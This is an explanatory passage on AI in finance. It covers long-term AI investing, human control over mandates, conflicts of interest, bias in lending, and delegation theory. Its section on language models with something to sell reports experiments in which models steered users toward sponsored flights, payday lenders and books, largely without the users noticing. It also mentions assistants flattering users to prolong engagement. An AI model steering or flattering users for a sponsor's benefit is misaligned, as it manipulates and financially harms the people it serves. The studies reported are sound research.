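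Short horizons can also be more dangerous, because mistakes can accumulate faster than people can react, as they did at Knight Capital. A long-term commitment leaves time to think. The scheme can spend three weeks checking its £50 million investment at a cost of £50,000, or 0.1% of the sum, but a trader can't spend three weeks on an order. So a long horizon often makes human review practical, though the reviewer may still be wrong.

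### Sticking to the plan in a crash

People tend to abandon good plans over long horizons. The research firm Morningstar estimated that mutual fund investors earned 6.0% a year from 2013 to 2022, when holding the funds throughout would have earned them 7.7%, and attributed the gap to poorly timed trades. CXO Advisory, which reports the estimate, questions it. People who save a little every month can also earn less than a fund's published return without timing their trades badly, so bad timing may account for less than the full 1.7-percentage-point gap.

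AI agents can make the same mistake. In Wang's replay of the 2020 crash, the agents held on average 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak on 19 February and 14% at its low on 23 March. By the end of June, after most of the rebound, they held only 42%. A simple trend-following rule, which made no forecasts, earned more than every agent in that period. The agents were trading weekly rather than investing for decades, and the six models were small to mid-size, so stronger models might do better. Still, replacing a nervous manager with an AI agent isn't enough to ensure that a long-term plan is followed.

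The agents did follow written rules reliably. When Wang added an instruction to keep 30% in cash in uncertain or falling markets, one agent's holdings of shares fell by about 30 percentage points, with a drop in all six paired comparisons. A scheme that has decided on an investment policy can therefore write it as a rule and expect an agent to follow it.

Rebalancing is the obvious candidate for automation. Suppose a scheme has £100 million, with 60% in shares and 40% in bonds, and shares fall by a third. It now has £40 million in each. A rule to restore the 60/40 split would sell £8 million of bonds to buy shares, which many people would find hard to do in a crash. The table shows what the portfolio would be worth later if bond prices stayed the same.

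| Action after the fall | Shares recover fully | Shares fall by another third |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule | £104 million | £64 million |
| Do nothing | £100 million | £66.7 million |
| Sell half the shares | £90 million | £73.3 million |

Overriding the rebalancing rule after shares fall is a short-term bet that they will keep falling, and it loses money if they recover. A long investment horizon is no evidence that a committee is good at making such bets. If the committee has to approve every quarterly rebalancing, it has 60 chances to make one over 15 years.

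### How well AI invests over longer periods

Many early claims for AI investing came from very short tests. FinMem's developers, for example, reported that their trading agent gained 62% on Tesla shares over about six months. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, and FinMem gained 20% with one version of GPT-4o and 5% with another. When they tested such agents over two decades on more than 100 shares, including those of companies since delisted, the reported advantages largely disappeared. The agents were too cautious in rising markets and took heavy losses in falling ones.

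Those were 2024 models, but the way people test agents is still a problem. Hedge funds commonly test a strategy over at least one full market cycle, with both a rise and a fall, according to *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (2026). Widely used research datasets, however, cover only one or two years. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) finds that the advantages developers report shrink in longer and wider tests.

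*Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment* (2026) reports better results. Its AI system had a Sharpe ratio (return above cash divided by its variability) of 1.09 over a medium-term test, against 0.27 for the S&P 500. In an earlier test of about six months, the system's ratio was 8.16. The paper attributes the drop to a worse market, since the index's ratio also fell, from 2.09. That explanation is reasonable, but anyone who had judged the system on the earlier test would have expected far too much.

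AI can also plan over long periods when the environment is stable. In *FM-Bench* (2026), language models ran a simulated football club for 20 seasons and made spending decisions whose benefits might arrive years later. All 15 models lasted the full 20 seasons, and the best first-time human player ranked only at the bottom of the models' table. The better models sensibly cut back on slow investments as the end approached. These results count against the idea that only people can plan over decades, although the game, unlike a pension scheme, has fixed rules and a known end date.

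The most direct attempt to automate long-term investing is DBOT, which Dhar and Sedoc (2025) built to value companies in the manner of Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor known for publishing thousands of valuations. In 2015 Dhar had thought this impossible, because long-term investing offered too few examples to train a machine. DBOT avoids that problem by using a language model to apply Damodaran's published method instead of learning from thousands of past outcomes. The shortage of examples therefore no longer prevents anyone from building such a system, but it still makes it hard to show that the system works.

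DBOT's agents collect a company's accounts, analysts' estimates and news, then set four inputs: sales growth, profit margin, cost of capital and sales per unit of invested capital. A spreadsheet turns these into a value per share. In November 2024, DBOT valued BYD, the Chinese carmaker, at about $420 a share when the price was about $254. About 89% of the value it gave BYD's operations came from cash the company was expected to earn after the tenth year. Comparing the forecasts with ten years of results would therefore test only a small part of the valuation.

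DBOT also recalculated the value for 40 combinations of growth and profit margin. The results ran from $418 to $469, and all made the shares look cheap. Damodaran thought the report "for the most part, well done" but would have started from three other questions: whether drivers would switch to electric cars as smoothly as predicted, what the Chinese government would do, and whether the market would split, leaving BYD with the cheaper cars. A bad answer to any of these could put BYD's growth and margin outside the 40 combinations. Dhar and Sedoc found that DBOT couldn't yet generate comparable questions by itself, and expected an expert to supply them for the foreseeable future. DBOT ran on GPT-4o models, so a current model may well generate better questions.

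Their valuations of SpaceX also differed in 2026. Its stock market listing valued the company at $1.77 trillion, Damodaran valued it at about $1.2 trillion and DBOT at roughly $600 billion, according to Sincere's *My Interview with AI Expert, Author, and Professor Vasant Dhar*. Dhar explained that DBOT treated the AI part of the business as too uncertain, while Damodaran took more of the company's figures at face value. Nobody will know for years which valuation was closest, but an investor can already compare the assumptions behind them and judge which are believable. Dhar told Sincere he would never buy a share on an AI's answer alone. In *What Does it Mean to Be Human?*, he sees DBOT's more obvious use as letting analysts run many scenarios that would take them months by hand.

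### Control over the mandate, the assumptions and the irreversible steps

The case for human control over long-term investments therefore depends on the decision. People should set the mandate, because it depends on what the client wants and how much loss the client can bear. They should question the assumptions, because a wrong one can go unnoticed for years and will not show up in returns in time. They should also approve any step that would be expensive to undo. Routine rebalancing meets none of these conditions, so a system can do it within limits that people have set.

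Ang and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which 44 AI agents choose a long-term mix of assets and people write the investment policy statement, the document that sets a fund's objectives and limits. The agents may not buy anything outside the permitted list or stray too far from the benchmark. They are allowed to miss softer targets, such as a range for how much the portfolio's value should vary, but must explain why. In a trial run for March 2026, the portfolio's expected variability was 7.5%, below the target range of 8% to 12%, and the agents flagged this for the investment committee. The agents can't edit the policy, and people must approve any large change that the agents make to their own instructions.

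All 18 asset classes in the trial were easy to sell, so a scheme that also buys unlisted funds would need to add a rule that no agent can sign a commitment. Ang and colleagues also warn that a committee may approve the agents' proposals without scrutiny, and suggest requiring it to record a response to each flagged deviation. The record would provide some evidence of whether members had engaged with the problem, although they could still write only "noted" each time.

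A committee with authority over the mandate can still panic during a crash and rewrite the policy instead of overriding a trade. Without that authority, though, it could not respond when the client's needs change. A scheme could instead require a second vote 30 days later for any change prompted by market prices alone, and let changes prompted by the client's circumstances take effect immediately.

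## Can AI reduce conflicts of interest and bias in financial decisions?

A pension committee that panics in a crash gains nothing from its mistake, but some people who make or advise on financial decisions do gain from bad ones. An adviser may earn commission on an expensive fund, and a loan examiner may earn a bonus by refusing customers the lender would have wanted. Software earns no salary or commission, so many people hope it will be more objective, meaning free of the decision-maker's interests, loyalties and habitual errors. Whether it is more objective depends on why the human decisions were bad and on what the firm running the software stands to gain.

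### Three faults behind one bad recommendation

Suppose a saver uses the fund app described earlier to invest £10,000 for 20 years. Two funds each earn 5% a year before fees. An index fund charges 0.2% and would leave the saver with about £25,500, while a managed fund charges 1.5% and would leave about £19,900. The app recommends the managed fund. There are three possible reasons:

- **Conflict of interest.** The managed fund pays the firm a commission and the index fund doesn't.
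- **Mistaken belief.** The firm earns the same either way, but whoever wrote the rule sincerely expects the managed fund to do better because it has had three good years.
- **Bias against a group.** The app recommends the index fund to most savers but the managed fund to people in certain postcodes, even when their needs are the same.

The firm can tell these faults apart by changing one fact and running the case again. If the app switches to the index fund when the firm removes the commission, the fault is a conflict of interest. If it switches when the firm corrects the forecast, the fault is a mistaken belief. If it switches when only the postcode changes, the fault is bias. The three can occur together, and fixing one does not fix the others.

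The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts and managers, has separate standards for these faults. Its members must use reasonable care and judgement to stay independent and objective, and may not accept gifts or pay that could reasonably be expected to compromise this. Since 2024 they must also avoid conflicts of interest or disclose them fully and fairly. A different standard covers mistaken beliefs by requiring a reasonable basis for every recommendation, and the duty to deal fairly with clients covers unequal treatment. These standards bind people, so a fund manager can't transfer these duties to a model. *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence in Investment Management* (Preece, 2022), published by the institute, sets out ethical questions for each step of building and using an AI system.

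### What software could do better

Software has no bonus to protect and no client to keep sweet, and it can apply one rule to every case. Its objective may also be open to inspection. Suppose the app scores each fund as

score = *r* + *w* · *c*

where *r* is the saver's expected yearly return after fees, *c* is what the firm earns each year, both as percentages of the investment, and *w* is the weight the firm gives to its own earnings.

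| Fund | *r* | *c* | Score if *w* = 0 | Score if *w* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index fund | 4.8 | 0.1 | 4.80 | 4.83 |
| Slightly dearer fund | 4.7 | 0.6 | 4.70 | 4.88 |
| Expensive managed fund | 3.5 | 1.0 | 3.50 | 3.80 |

A firm recommends a worse fund over a better one when *w* is greater than the gap in *r* divided by the gap in *c*. That threshold is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, for the slightly more expensive fund and 1.3/0.9, or about 1.4, for the expensive managed fund. A firm with a weight of 0.3 would therefore never recommend the expensive managed fund, and an auditor looking for terrible recommendations would find none. But every saver would get the second-best fund, which would cost each of them about £480 over 20 years.

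An inspector who can read the formula will see *w*. Nobody can read a neural network's objective that way, so the firm has to test how the network behaves. It could run 1,000 savers through the app twice, with and without the commission data. Suppose the recommendation changes in ten cases, each time towards the fund that pays more commission. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all ten going that way would be about 1 in 1,000. A human adviser can't take this test, because they would remember their first answer and probably guess why they were being asked again.

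### Analysts whose employers want the company's business

Research analysts at banks and brokers publish ratings telling investors to buy, hold or sell a company's shares. Their employers may also want to sell services to that company, such as arranging a share issue, and a "sell" rating can make that harder. FA Magazine's *Robot Analysts Outwit Humans on Investment Picks, Study Shows* points out that analysts also want to stay on good terms with the company's managers.

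Coleman, Merkley and Pacelli (2022), in *Human Versus Machine*, compared these analysts with "robo-analysts", computer programs that produce ratings with some human help. Robo-analysts gave a more balanced mix of ratings and were less likely to recommend fashionable "glamour" shares. They were also less likely to recommend companies that were likely to need an investment bank, which is the finding most directly relevant to conflicts of interest.

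*Man versus Machine* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020), by the same three researchers, gives more figures from an earlier draft. They collected about 75,000 reports from seven robo-analyst firms over 15 years. For a given share, these firms were 14% less likely than traditional analysts to have a "buy" rating and 16% more likely to have a "sell". Portfolios that followed the robo-analysts' "buy" ratings earned abnormal returns (returns beyond what their risk would explain) of 6.4% to 6.9% a year, compared with 1.2% to 1.7% for portfolios that followed the human analysts'.

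The "sell" ratings performed less well. If anything, shares that robo-analysts rated "sell" went on to earn positive abnormal returns, so some of the extra "sell" ratings may have been mistakes, even though robo-analysts have fewer conflicts of interest.

The two sides of the comparison also differ in both method and employer. A firm that sells only research has little reason to flatter a company, whether its analysts are people or programs. An investment bank that built its own robo-analyst could train it on the bank's past ratings and get similarly flattering ones. The evidence therefore shows that automated research can be less conflicted, but it doesn't separate the effect of automation from the effect of who pays for the research.

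### Advisers who buy the same bad funds

Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, used data from two large Canadian firms and found that advisers mostly invested their own money the same way as their clients'. They traded often, chased funds that had recently done well, preferred expensive, actively managed funds and diversified too little. This is evidence against the idea that commissions cause bad advice, because we would then expect advisers to invest more sensibly for themselves.

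In a 2018 draft, Linnainmaa and colleagues describe 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients between 1999 and 2013. Advisers paid an average of 2.43% a year in fees on the funds they held, slightly more than the 2.36% their clients paid. After fees, both groups trailed comparable passive investments by about 3 percentage points a year, or about C$1,660 on the average client account of C$55,300.

Advisers probably didn't buy these funds only to persuade clients to do the same. Clients couldn't see an adviser's portfolio unless the adviser showed it to them, and advisers kept buying expensive funds after leaving the industry. The average adviser would have earned more by copying the clients. The researchers could also check that advisers were influencing clients, and not merely attracting people who already shared their views, by looking at clients who moved to someone else after their adviser died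 or retired.

In 2015 the US Council of Economic Advisers estimated that ending financial advice skewed by conflicts of interest would add about 1 percentage point a year to returns on retirement savings. Linnainmaa and colleagues expect a smaller gain, because an adviser who sincerely believes in expensive funds will recommend them even without a commission.

The Canadian study doesn't rule out conflicts of interest altogether. Some advisers may be driven by commission even if most aren't, and other firms and countries may differ. A firm can also profit from its advisers' sincerity by hiring people who honestly believe in the products it wants to sell. That didn't explain the Canadian results, since these advisers were franchisees whom the firms barely screened. But the possibility is worrying for anyone choosing an AI model, because a firm could test several and keep the one whose recommendations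 happen to be the most profitable, without instructing any of them to favour its products.

Software could prevent some errors caused by mistaken beliefs. For example, a rule that picks the cheapest fund tracking a broad index will never choose a fund because it did well last year. But language models acquire preferences in training. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for investment advice with different budgets, time spans, risk tolerances and market conditions. They used the Gini index to measure how concentrated the recommendations were. The index is zero if a model recommends every product equally often and approaches one if a few products get nearly all the recommendations. The average was about 0.93. Apple and Microsoft were favourites across the models, and prompts meant to remove the bias did not eliminate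 it.

A high Gini index is not always a fault, though. One of the models, Gemini 1.5 Flash, named only 12 mutual funds in the whole study. If those were low-cost, diversified funds, that was better advice than spreading savers' money evenly over thousands of bad ones. Concentration is more dangerous with single shares, because a saver who holds mostly Apple and Microsoft depends on two companies. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may recommend different investments.

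*Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) examines conflicts between a model's investment preferences and those of the firm using it. Its experiment gives models balanced arguments for and against an investment, so any consistent lean must come from the model. A firm that wants to invest in energy might find its model steering it towards technology. The firm's conflict-of-interest checks would miss this bias because no payment is behind it.

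### A loan examiner's bonus

A conflict of interest can produce bias against a group even when nobody dislikes that group. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) describes an example at a British lender that made small, short-term loans at interest rates averaging about 600%. The examiners who decided whether to lend to first-time customers earned a bonus that rose with the number of loans they made and fell with the number that defaulted in the first few months. But the lender earned most of its profit later, when customers topped up their loans over the next year or two.

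Suppose two applicants would be equally profitable over two years, but one has irregular pay and is more likely to miss an early instalment. The lender should have no preference between them. An examiner paid this bonus would prefer the one with regular pay. If irregular pay is more common among immigrants, the examiner will turn away too many of them.

To measure this, Dobbie and colleagues used the fact that branches assigned applicants to examiners in rotation, more or less at random, and that some examiners were stricter than others. Suppose a lenient examiner lends to 75 of every 100 applicants and a strict one to 65. Their applicants are alike on average, so if the lenient examiner's group earns the lender £2,000 more, the ten extra borrowers brought in about £200 each. These are the marginal applicants, whose loans depended on which examiner they got. If examiners treat groups equally,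 marginal applicants from each group should be about equally profitable. If one group's are much more profitable, examiners have been holding that group to a higher standard.

Across 45,507 applications, marginal immigrant applicants brought in £570 more than marginal applicants born in the UK, and marginal older applicants brought in £347 more than marginal younger ones. Women and men did not differ significantly. The same test using early default, which determined the bonus, found no significant difference for any group, but those estimates are imprecise and don't rule out moderate differences. Prejudice seems an unlikely explanation for the immigrant gap, since the branches usually matched immigrants with examiners of the same background.

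Dobbie and colleagues then trained a model to predict long-run profit. They started with the loans made by the most lenient examiners and asked what would happen if someone refused a further 8.5% of applicants:

| Who chooses the extra refusals | Change in profit per applicant |
|---|---|
| Stricter examiners | −£29 |
| Model using all the data | +£38 |
| Model without nationality, age or gender | +£33 |

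Dropping the three sensitive characteristics cost the lender only £5 per applicant. The researchers estimate that profit per applicant would rise by 21% if the full model made every decision, but this relies on the strong assumption that the model correctly predicts the profit from people who never took out a loan. They found no sign of bias in the full model's predictions by nationality, age or gender.

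The lender's examiners were nearly as good as a model at avoiding early defaults, which is what the lender paid them to do. The lender could have changed their bonus instead of buying a model, but six in ten examiners left within six months, too soon to reward them for profits two years away. Staff turnover doesn't limit a model, so a lender can give it a longer-term objective.

But this objective is still the lender's. At 600% interest, a very profitable customer may be one who keeps borrowing and would have been better off if refused. The model removes a conflict of interest between the examiner and the lender, but not the one between the lender and the borrower. Dobbie and colleagues say they could not measure whether the loans made borrowers better off, so equal access to such loans isn't obviously a benefit.

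### Mortgage prices without a face-to-face meeting

An online lender's system processes applications without a face-to-face meeting, so a borrower's face or accent can't affect its decisions. In *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) examined whether this leads to fairer mortgage rates in the US. They studied mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, and by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government insurer. This backing removes most of the lender's credit risk, which makes it harder to justify charging one borrower more than another who poses the same risk.

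Latino and Black borrowers paid significantly higher mortgage rates than other borrowers with equivalent risk, particularly in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. The difference cost them more than $450 million a year. On loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the gap was about the same at online and traditional lenders. On FHA loans, online lenders had smaller gaps than traditional ones for loans made from 2009 to 2015 and for refinancing in 2018 and 2019.

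Automation helped in part of the market and made little difference in the rest. A pricing system can charge different rates by race even without data on borrowers' race. If people in some neighbourhoods have fewer lenders to choose from and accept higher rates, a system that maximises profit can learn to charge more there, even though it applies the same rule to everyone. Lenders usually leave race and gender out of their models to comply with the law, but Coots, Bartlett and colleagues point out that such models can still favour some groups by accident.

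A person checking the results may not correct this bias. In the Joint Research Centre experiment described earlier, professionals using a discriminatory model chose fewer women than professionals with no model. A lender does better to test its system before launch by comparing the rates it offers to borrowers of equal risk.

### How the firm's interests get into the system

The most obvious place where a conflict of interest could be hidden is the weight *w* in the fund app's formula, which a careful firm will set to zero. It could also be hidden in at least four other places.

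An app that ranks funds perfectly can still recommend only the products on the firm's list, and the firm may have left out the cheapest. In 2022 the SEC charged three subsidiaries of the broker Charles Schwab over an automated adviser that advertised no advisory fee. An algorithm chose the portfolios, but people at Schwab had decided how much of each client's money would be held in cash, and Schwab's bank earned interest by lending that cash out. The SEC found that Schwab's own analysis showed the cash would leave clients with less money in most market conditions. The subsidiaries paid $187 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings.

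Training data can also introduce conflicts of interest. If a firm trains a model to imitate the advisers who sell the most, the model will learn to recommend the products that paid those advisers the most. This can happen even if the data doesn't include commissions, and an inspector wouldn't detect the problem by searching the code for them.

A firm using a language model can also add a sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. This takes a minute and needs no retraining, and customers don't normally see the prompt.

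The last is the choice of questions. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes how an assistant can favour a product by asking about the feature in which that product excels. Suppose the fund app asks savers whether they want an experienced manager but never whether they care about fees. Most will say yes to the manager. The app can then rank the funds accurately by their answers and still put the expensive fund first. An audit of the ranking alone would find nothing wrong. The paper tests this with simulated shoppers, so it shows that this can work but not how often firms do it.

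### Language models with something to sell

Companies have been putting advertising into AI assistants since 2025, and OpenAI began testing it in ChatGPT in January 2026. Several experiments have measured how models behave when the firm running them has a product to promote.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 language models to recommend flights. The system prompt encouraged, but did not require, the models to favour airlines that paid the company commission. Each model chose between a sponsored flight and a similar one at roughly half the price. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Newer versions have since replaced these models and may behave differently.

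On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. So a single line about sponsors produced both a conflict of interest and unequal treatment. Charging the rich more might be defensible, but the company hadn't asked for that and might not know it was happening.

The test closest to finance involved payday loans, which are small, short-term and very expensive. When a user described money troubles and the sponsors were payday lenders, GPT-5.1 recommended one of the lenders 71% of the time. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on other models. Two older OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted any reply that named a lender, even to warn against it, but a check of 30 replies suggested that this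 inflated the figures by less than two percentage points.

Maier and colleagues also found that the open models' rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% when users of the flight service first asked for a neutral comparison table. A saver could use the same easy defence by asking the fund app for a table of fees. But the saver has to think of asking, and someone who urgently needs cash probably won't. The researchers don't expect better-informed users or price-comparison sites to solve the payday-loan problem.

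Their first attempt at the flight test showed a sponsored rate of 4.7%, when the original results implied about 65%. The second AI model they used to classify the replies was running out of space before it could answer, so the software recorded every case as "unclear". A bank that made the same mistake when checking its own system would conclude that its adviser was almost free of bias.

These experiments measured what the models recommended, but people can ignore a recommendation. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether they do. In two experiments, 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive, using either an ordinary search engine or a conversation with an AI model. A fifth of the books, picked at random, were sponsored. With the search engine, which displayed sponsored books prominently, 22.4% of people chose one. When the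 AI tried to persuade people to choose a sponsored book, 61.2% did, and most didn't notice they were being steered. Labelling the books "Sponsored" made no significant difference, which is evidence against policies that rely on disclosure.

People may be warier when choosing a pension fund than a free book because more is at stake, but they may not be much better at spotting bad advice. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), participants made better decisions with an AI adviser that took their preferences into account than with one that didn't, but couldn't tell which was better. They also trusted an extroverted adviser more than a conscientious one, although the extroverted one gave worse advice. A firm that chose its adviser's personality by customer satisfaction would therefore choose the one that gave worse advice.

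### One rule for every client

The Canadian advisers had about 150 clients each. An adviser who steered all of them into the slightly more expensive fund would cost them £480 each over 20 years, or £72,000 in total. If an app with 100,000 users did the same, the total would be £48 million. About 700 human advisers would all have to make the same bad choice to do that much damage, and some would refuse, forget or disagree. Their inconsistency is a fault in other ways, but it limits how many clients a single bad choice can harm.

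If everybody's app favours the same few shares, the harm may extend beyond the clients. Zhi and colleagues warn that shared preferences could push up prices and feed bubbles. This is still speculative, because a bubble would require many people to follow the advice.

The same reach makes a correction quicker. Once the firm sets *w* to zero, the next 100,000 recommendations are free of that fault, whereas retraining 700 advisers could take years and wouldn't change the minds of those who believe in expensive funds. The firm still has to find and move the savers who already hold the wrong fund, but it has little reason to hurry because it loses income with each one.

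### Designing a system that owes loyalty to the client

A fiduciary is someone with a legal duty to act for another person with loyalty and care, such as a trustee or an investment adviser. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, set out a procedure for building systems that meet this duty. Applied to the fund app, it would run roughly as follows:

1. Define the context. The app recommends funds to ordinary savers and doesn't advise on tax or debt.
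2. Identify whom it serves, which means the savers and not the fund companies.
3. Work out what is in their interests. Clicks are poor evidence, because a saver who trades every day may enjoy it and still lose money by it.
4. Where savers' interests clash, balance them without favouring the firm.
5. Make the system loyal, so that its objective matches those interests.
6. Take care, by following professional standards such as the prudent investor rule, which bases a trustee's choices on modern portfolio theory.

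The order matters because the early steps settle questions that engineering cannot. A model that serves the fund companies fails at step two, even if it is perfectly accurate. Step three is the hardest because the firm has to judge what is good for people who may not know that themselves, and it can easily persuade itself that they need what it sells.

It is also hard to secure loyalty by correcting an AI system's output. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that a developer has a conflict whenever it both profits from a user's behaviour and controls the features that shape it. A developer that notices its assistant flattering users to keep them talking can fix the flattery, but the conflict remains when it makes its next decision. The paper treats the conflict as a breach of loyalty even if nobody is harmed. Its proposed remedies include an independent review of how the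 developer trains and tests the system, with written reasons wherever the developer put engagement ahead of users.

A firm can make some conflicts much smaller, which partly answers the objection that this standard is too strict because every business profits from its customers in some way. If the firm charges savers the same fee whichever fund they pick, *c* is equal for every fund, and the ranking is the same whatever the value of *w*. Nobody then has to trust the firm's account of its algorithm. Other conflicts remain, because a firm that charges 0.5% of the money it manages still loses income when a saver withdraws £10,000 to pay off a credit card, even if that is plainly the best use of the money. An app that never mentions debt may treat funds fairly and still give bad advice.

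### The SEC's abandoned rule

On 26 July 2023, the SEC voted three to two to propose a rule on conflicts of interest in "predictive data analytics". Brokers and investment advisers that used certain technology to deal with investors would have had to check whether it took the firm's own interests into account. If it put those interests ahead of investors', the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, not just disclose it to investors.

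Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC, argued that predictive technology let firms spread conflicted advice quickly to many people. Supporters also doubted that disclosure could work for a system that adapts to each user, since few people could understand the disclosure or act on it. Critics had already faulted trading apps for using prompts and game-like features to encourage more frequent trading.

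Opponents objected most strongly to the proposal's breadth. It covered almost any calculation that predicts or guides investment behaviour, which could include a spreadsheet or a simple retirement calculator. Firms might withdraw useful tools to avoid the cost of checking them. Critics also said that the law already dealt with conflicts, whatever the technology, mostly through disclosure and consent. Commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda voted against the proposal.

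The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, together with 13 other unfinished proposals, after a change of leadership. It said it did not intend to issue final rules on them and would issue a new proposal if it decided to act.

The critics were right that the rule was too broad. The supporters' doubts about disclosure look better founded now than in 2023, because Salvi and colleagues found that labels had no significant effect. A narrower rule might have met both concerns by covering only systems that recommend products and are designed in a way that lets the firm's earnings affect the choice. It would also have needed to cover skewed product lists.

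In the US, investment advisers, including automated ones, are still fiduciaries under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. They must eliminate conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent. Since 2020, Regulation Best Interest has also required brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. The Schwab case shows that the SEC can punish a firm over an automated adviser without a special rule, at least when the firm has misled its clients.

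Regulation Best Interest has a gap where software replaces salespeople. Brokers must mitigate conflicts that give an individual employee a reason to put the firm's interests or their own ahead of the customer's, and must eliminate short-term sales contests for particular investments. A model receives no bonus, so these provisions have little to apply to. For many of the firm's own conflicts, the rule requires only disclosure. A broker that replaced staff paid on commission with an app could therefore have fewer conflicts that it must mitigate, while the app pushed the same funds to many more people.

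## Keeping human control without restoring the conflict of interest

If a broker's app steers savers towards the funds that earn the broker most, someone with the power to overrule it can protect them. But an adviser on commission could use the same power to replace a good recommendation with one that pays a higher commission. A firm that wants human control therefore has to weigh the benefit of a reviewer's knowledge against the harm the reviewer's interests could do.

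### Bias against uncertainty

Economists call this a delegation problem. A principal, such as a firm or its client, lets a better-informed agent decide, although the agent wants something slightly different. Much of the theory builds on Bengt Holmström's *On The Theory of Delegation*. In a common version, the loss from a decision is the square of its distance from the best decision, which gives

expected loss = bias² + remaining uncertainty

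Bias is how far the decider leans to one side on average. Remaining uncertainty is the average squared error left after the decider has used all the available information.

Suppose the decision is how much of a saver's money to put in shares, measured in steps of 10 percentage points. An unbiased system that relies only on a questionnaire has a remaining uncertainty of 4, so it typically misses by two steps. An adviser who has also talked to the saver has a remaining uncertainty of 1.

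The adviser earns more from share funds and leans towards them. If this bias adds one step to each saver's allocation, the adviser's expected loss is 1² + 1 = 2, half the system's 4. If it adds 2.5 steps, the loss is 2.5² + 1 = 7.25, and savers would do better with the system. The two losses are equal at a bias of √3, or about 1.7 steps.

The system may have a bias of its own. If the firm has built it to add two steps, its expected loss is 2² + 4 = 8, and even the adviser with a bias of 2.5 has a slightly lower loss. If it adds only one step, its loss is 5 and that adviser is the worse choice again. A firm therefore needs to measure the bias in its software before deciding how much freedom to give its advisers.

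If the adviser types in what they know and the system decides, an adviser who wants the saver in shares can slant the report. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that a principal does better by handing over the decision than by relying on such reports, as long as the conflict of interest isn't too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Keeping a veto also typically leaves the principal worse off than handing over the decision completely, unless the conflict is extreme.

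A right to overrule may also give little control in practice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A superior who knows too little will approve a subordinate's proposal for fear of choosing something worse. Overload and urgency make this more likely. If a sales manager has to sign off 200 overrides a day, the advisers who request them have the real authority.

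Taking authority away from people has a drawback too, because they may stop gathering information. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt Aghion and Tirole's model to a person working with an AI. If the person's favourite option is worth 80% as much to the firm as the best one, then with the model's simplest effort costs, giving the AI the final say leaves the firm worse off than having no AI until the AI can find the best option 75% of the time. That result depends on people sharply reducing their effort as the AI improves, which Athey and colleagues assume but don't measure.

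### What happens when people overrule a system

The best-known evidence comes from hiring. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced job tests for low-skilled service work. Among managers with similar applicants, the more often a manager appeared to hire against the test's recommendations, the worse their hires were on average. If managers had overruled the test mainly because they knew something useful, their hires should have been better. The firms didn't assign discretion at random, though, and a job test is much simpler than a current AI system.

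*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared human and automated underwriting of car loans in a randomised experiment. Loans underwritten by the machine earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% fewer defaults. People did about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones. The gap was also wider at approval thresholds where the underwriters' interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's. Because the experiment compared people with a machine, it doesn't show what a person adds by reviewing the machine's proposals.

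Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested that more directly with 428 suppliers that let business customers pay later. All received credit scores and recommended credit limits from the same machine-learning model. From the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half also had a slider to raise or lower each customer's limit based on what they knew.

Over the next two months, late payments fell more among suppliers with the slider. Costello and colleagues estimate the difference at 13%. The gain came from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private ones with social media accounts.

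The slider worked less well where several suppliers competed for the same customer. Suppliers with the slider had worse payment records there than those without it, but their total orders grew more, so they may have accepted riskier customers to win sales. That could be good business for the supplier. It would be a conflict of interest if a salesperson on commission set the limits and the supplier bore the losses.

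*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring the conflict of interest. It examines a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company let an AI make every decision from 2021 until mid-2023, then gave the final say to newly hired loan officers, who meet each applicant for about 30 minutes. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that officers approved in 2024.

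Compared with the AI's proposed terms, the officers' decisions earned more on 52% of loans. But some of their mistakes were very expensive, so on average they earned less, by about 0.5% of the amount lent. The officers' comments and working conditions help to explain which decisions went well:

| Circumstance | Difference in the officer's contribution, as % of the amount lent |
|---|---|
| The borrower's family will support the loan | +0.86 |
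| The officer explains a lawsuit against the borrower | +0.60 |
| The officer writes an unusually long comment | +0.52 |
| The decision falls in the last working hour on a Friday | −0.63 |
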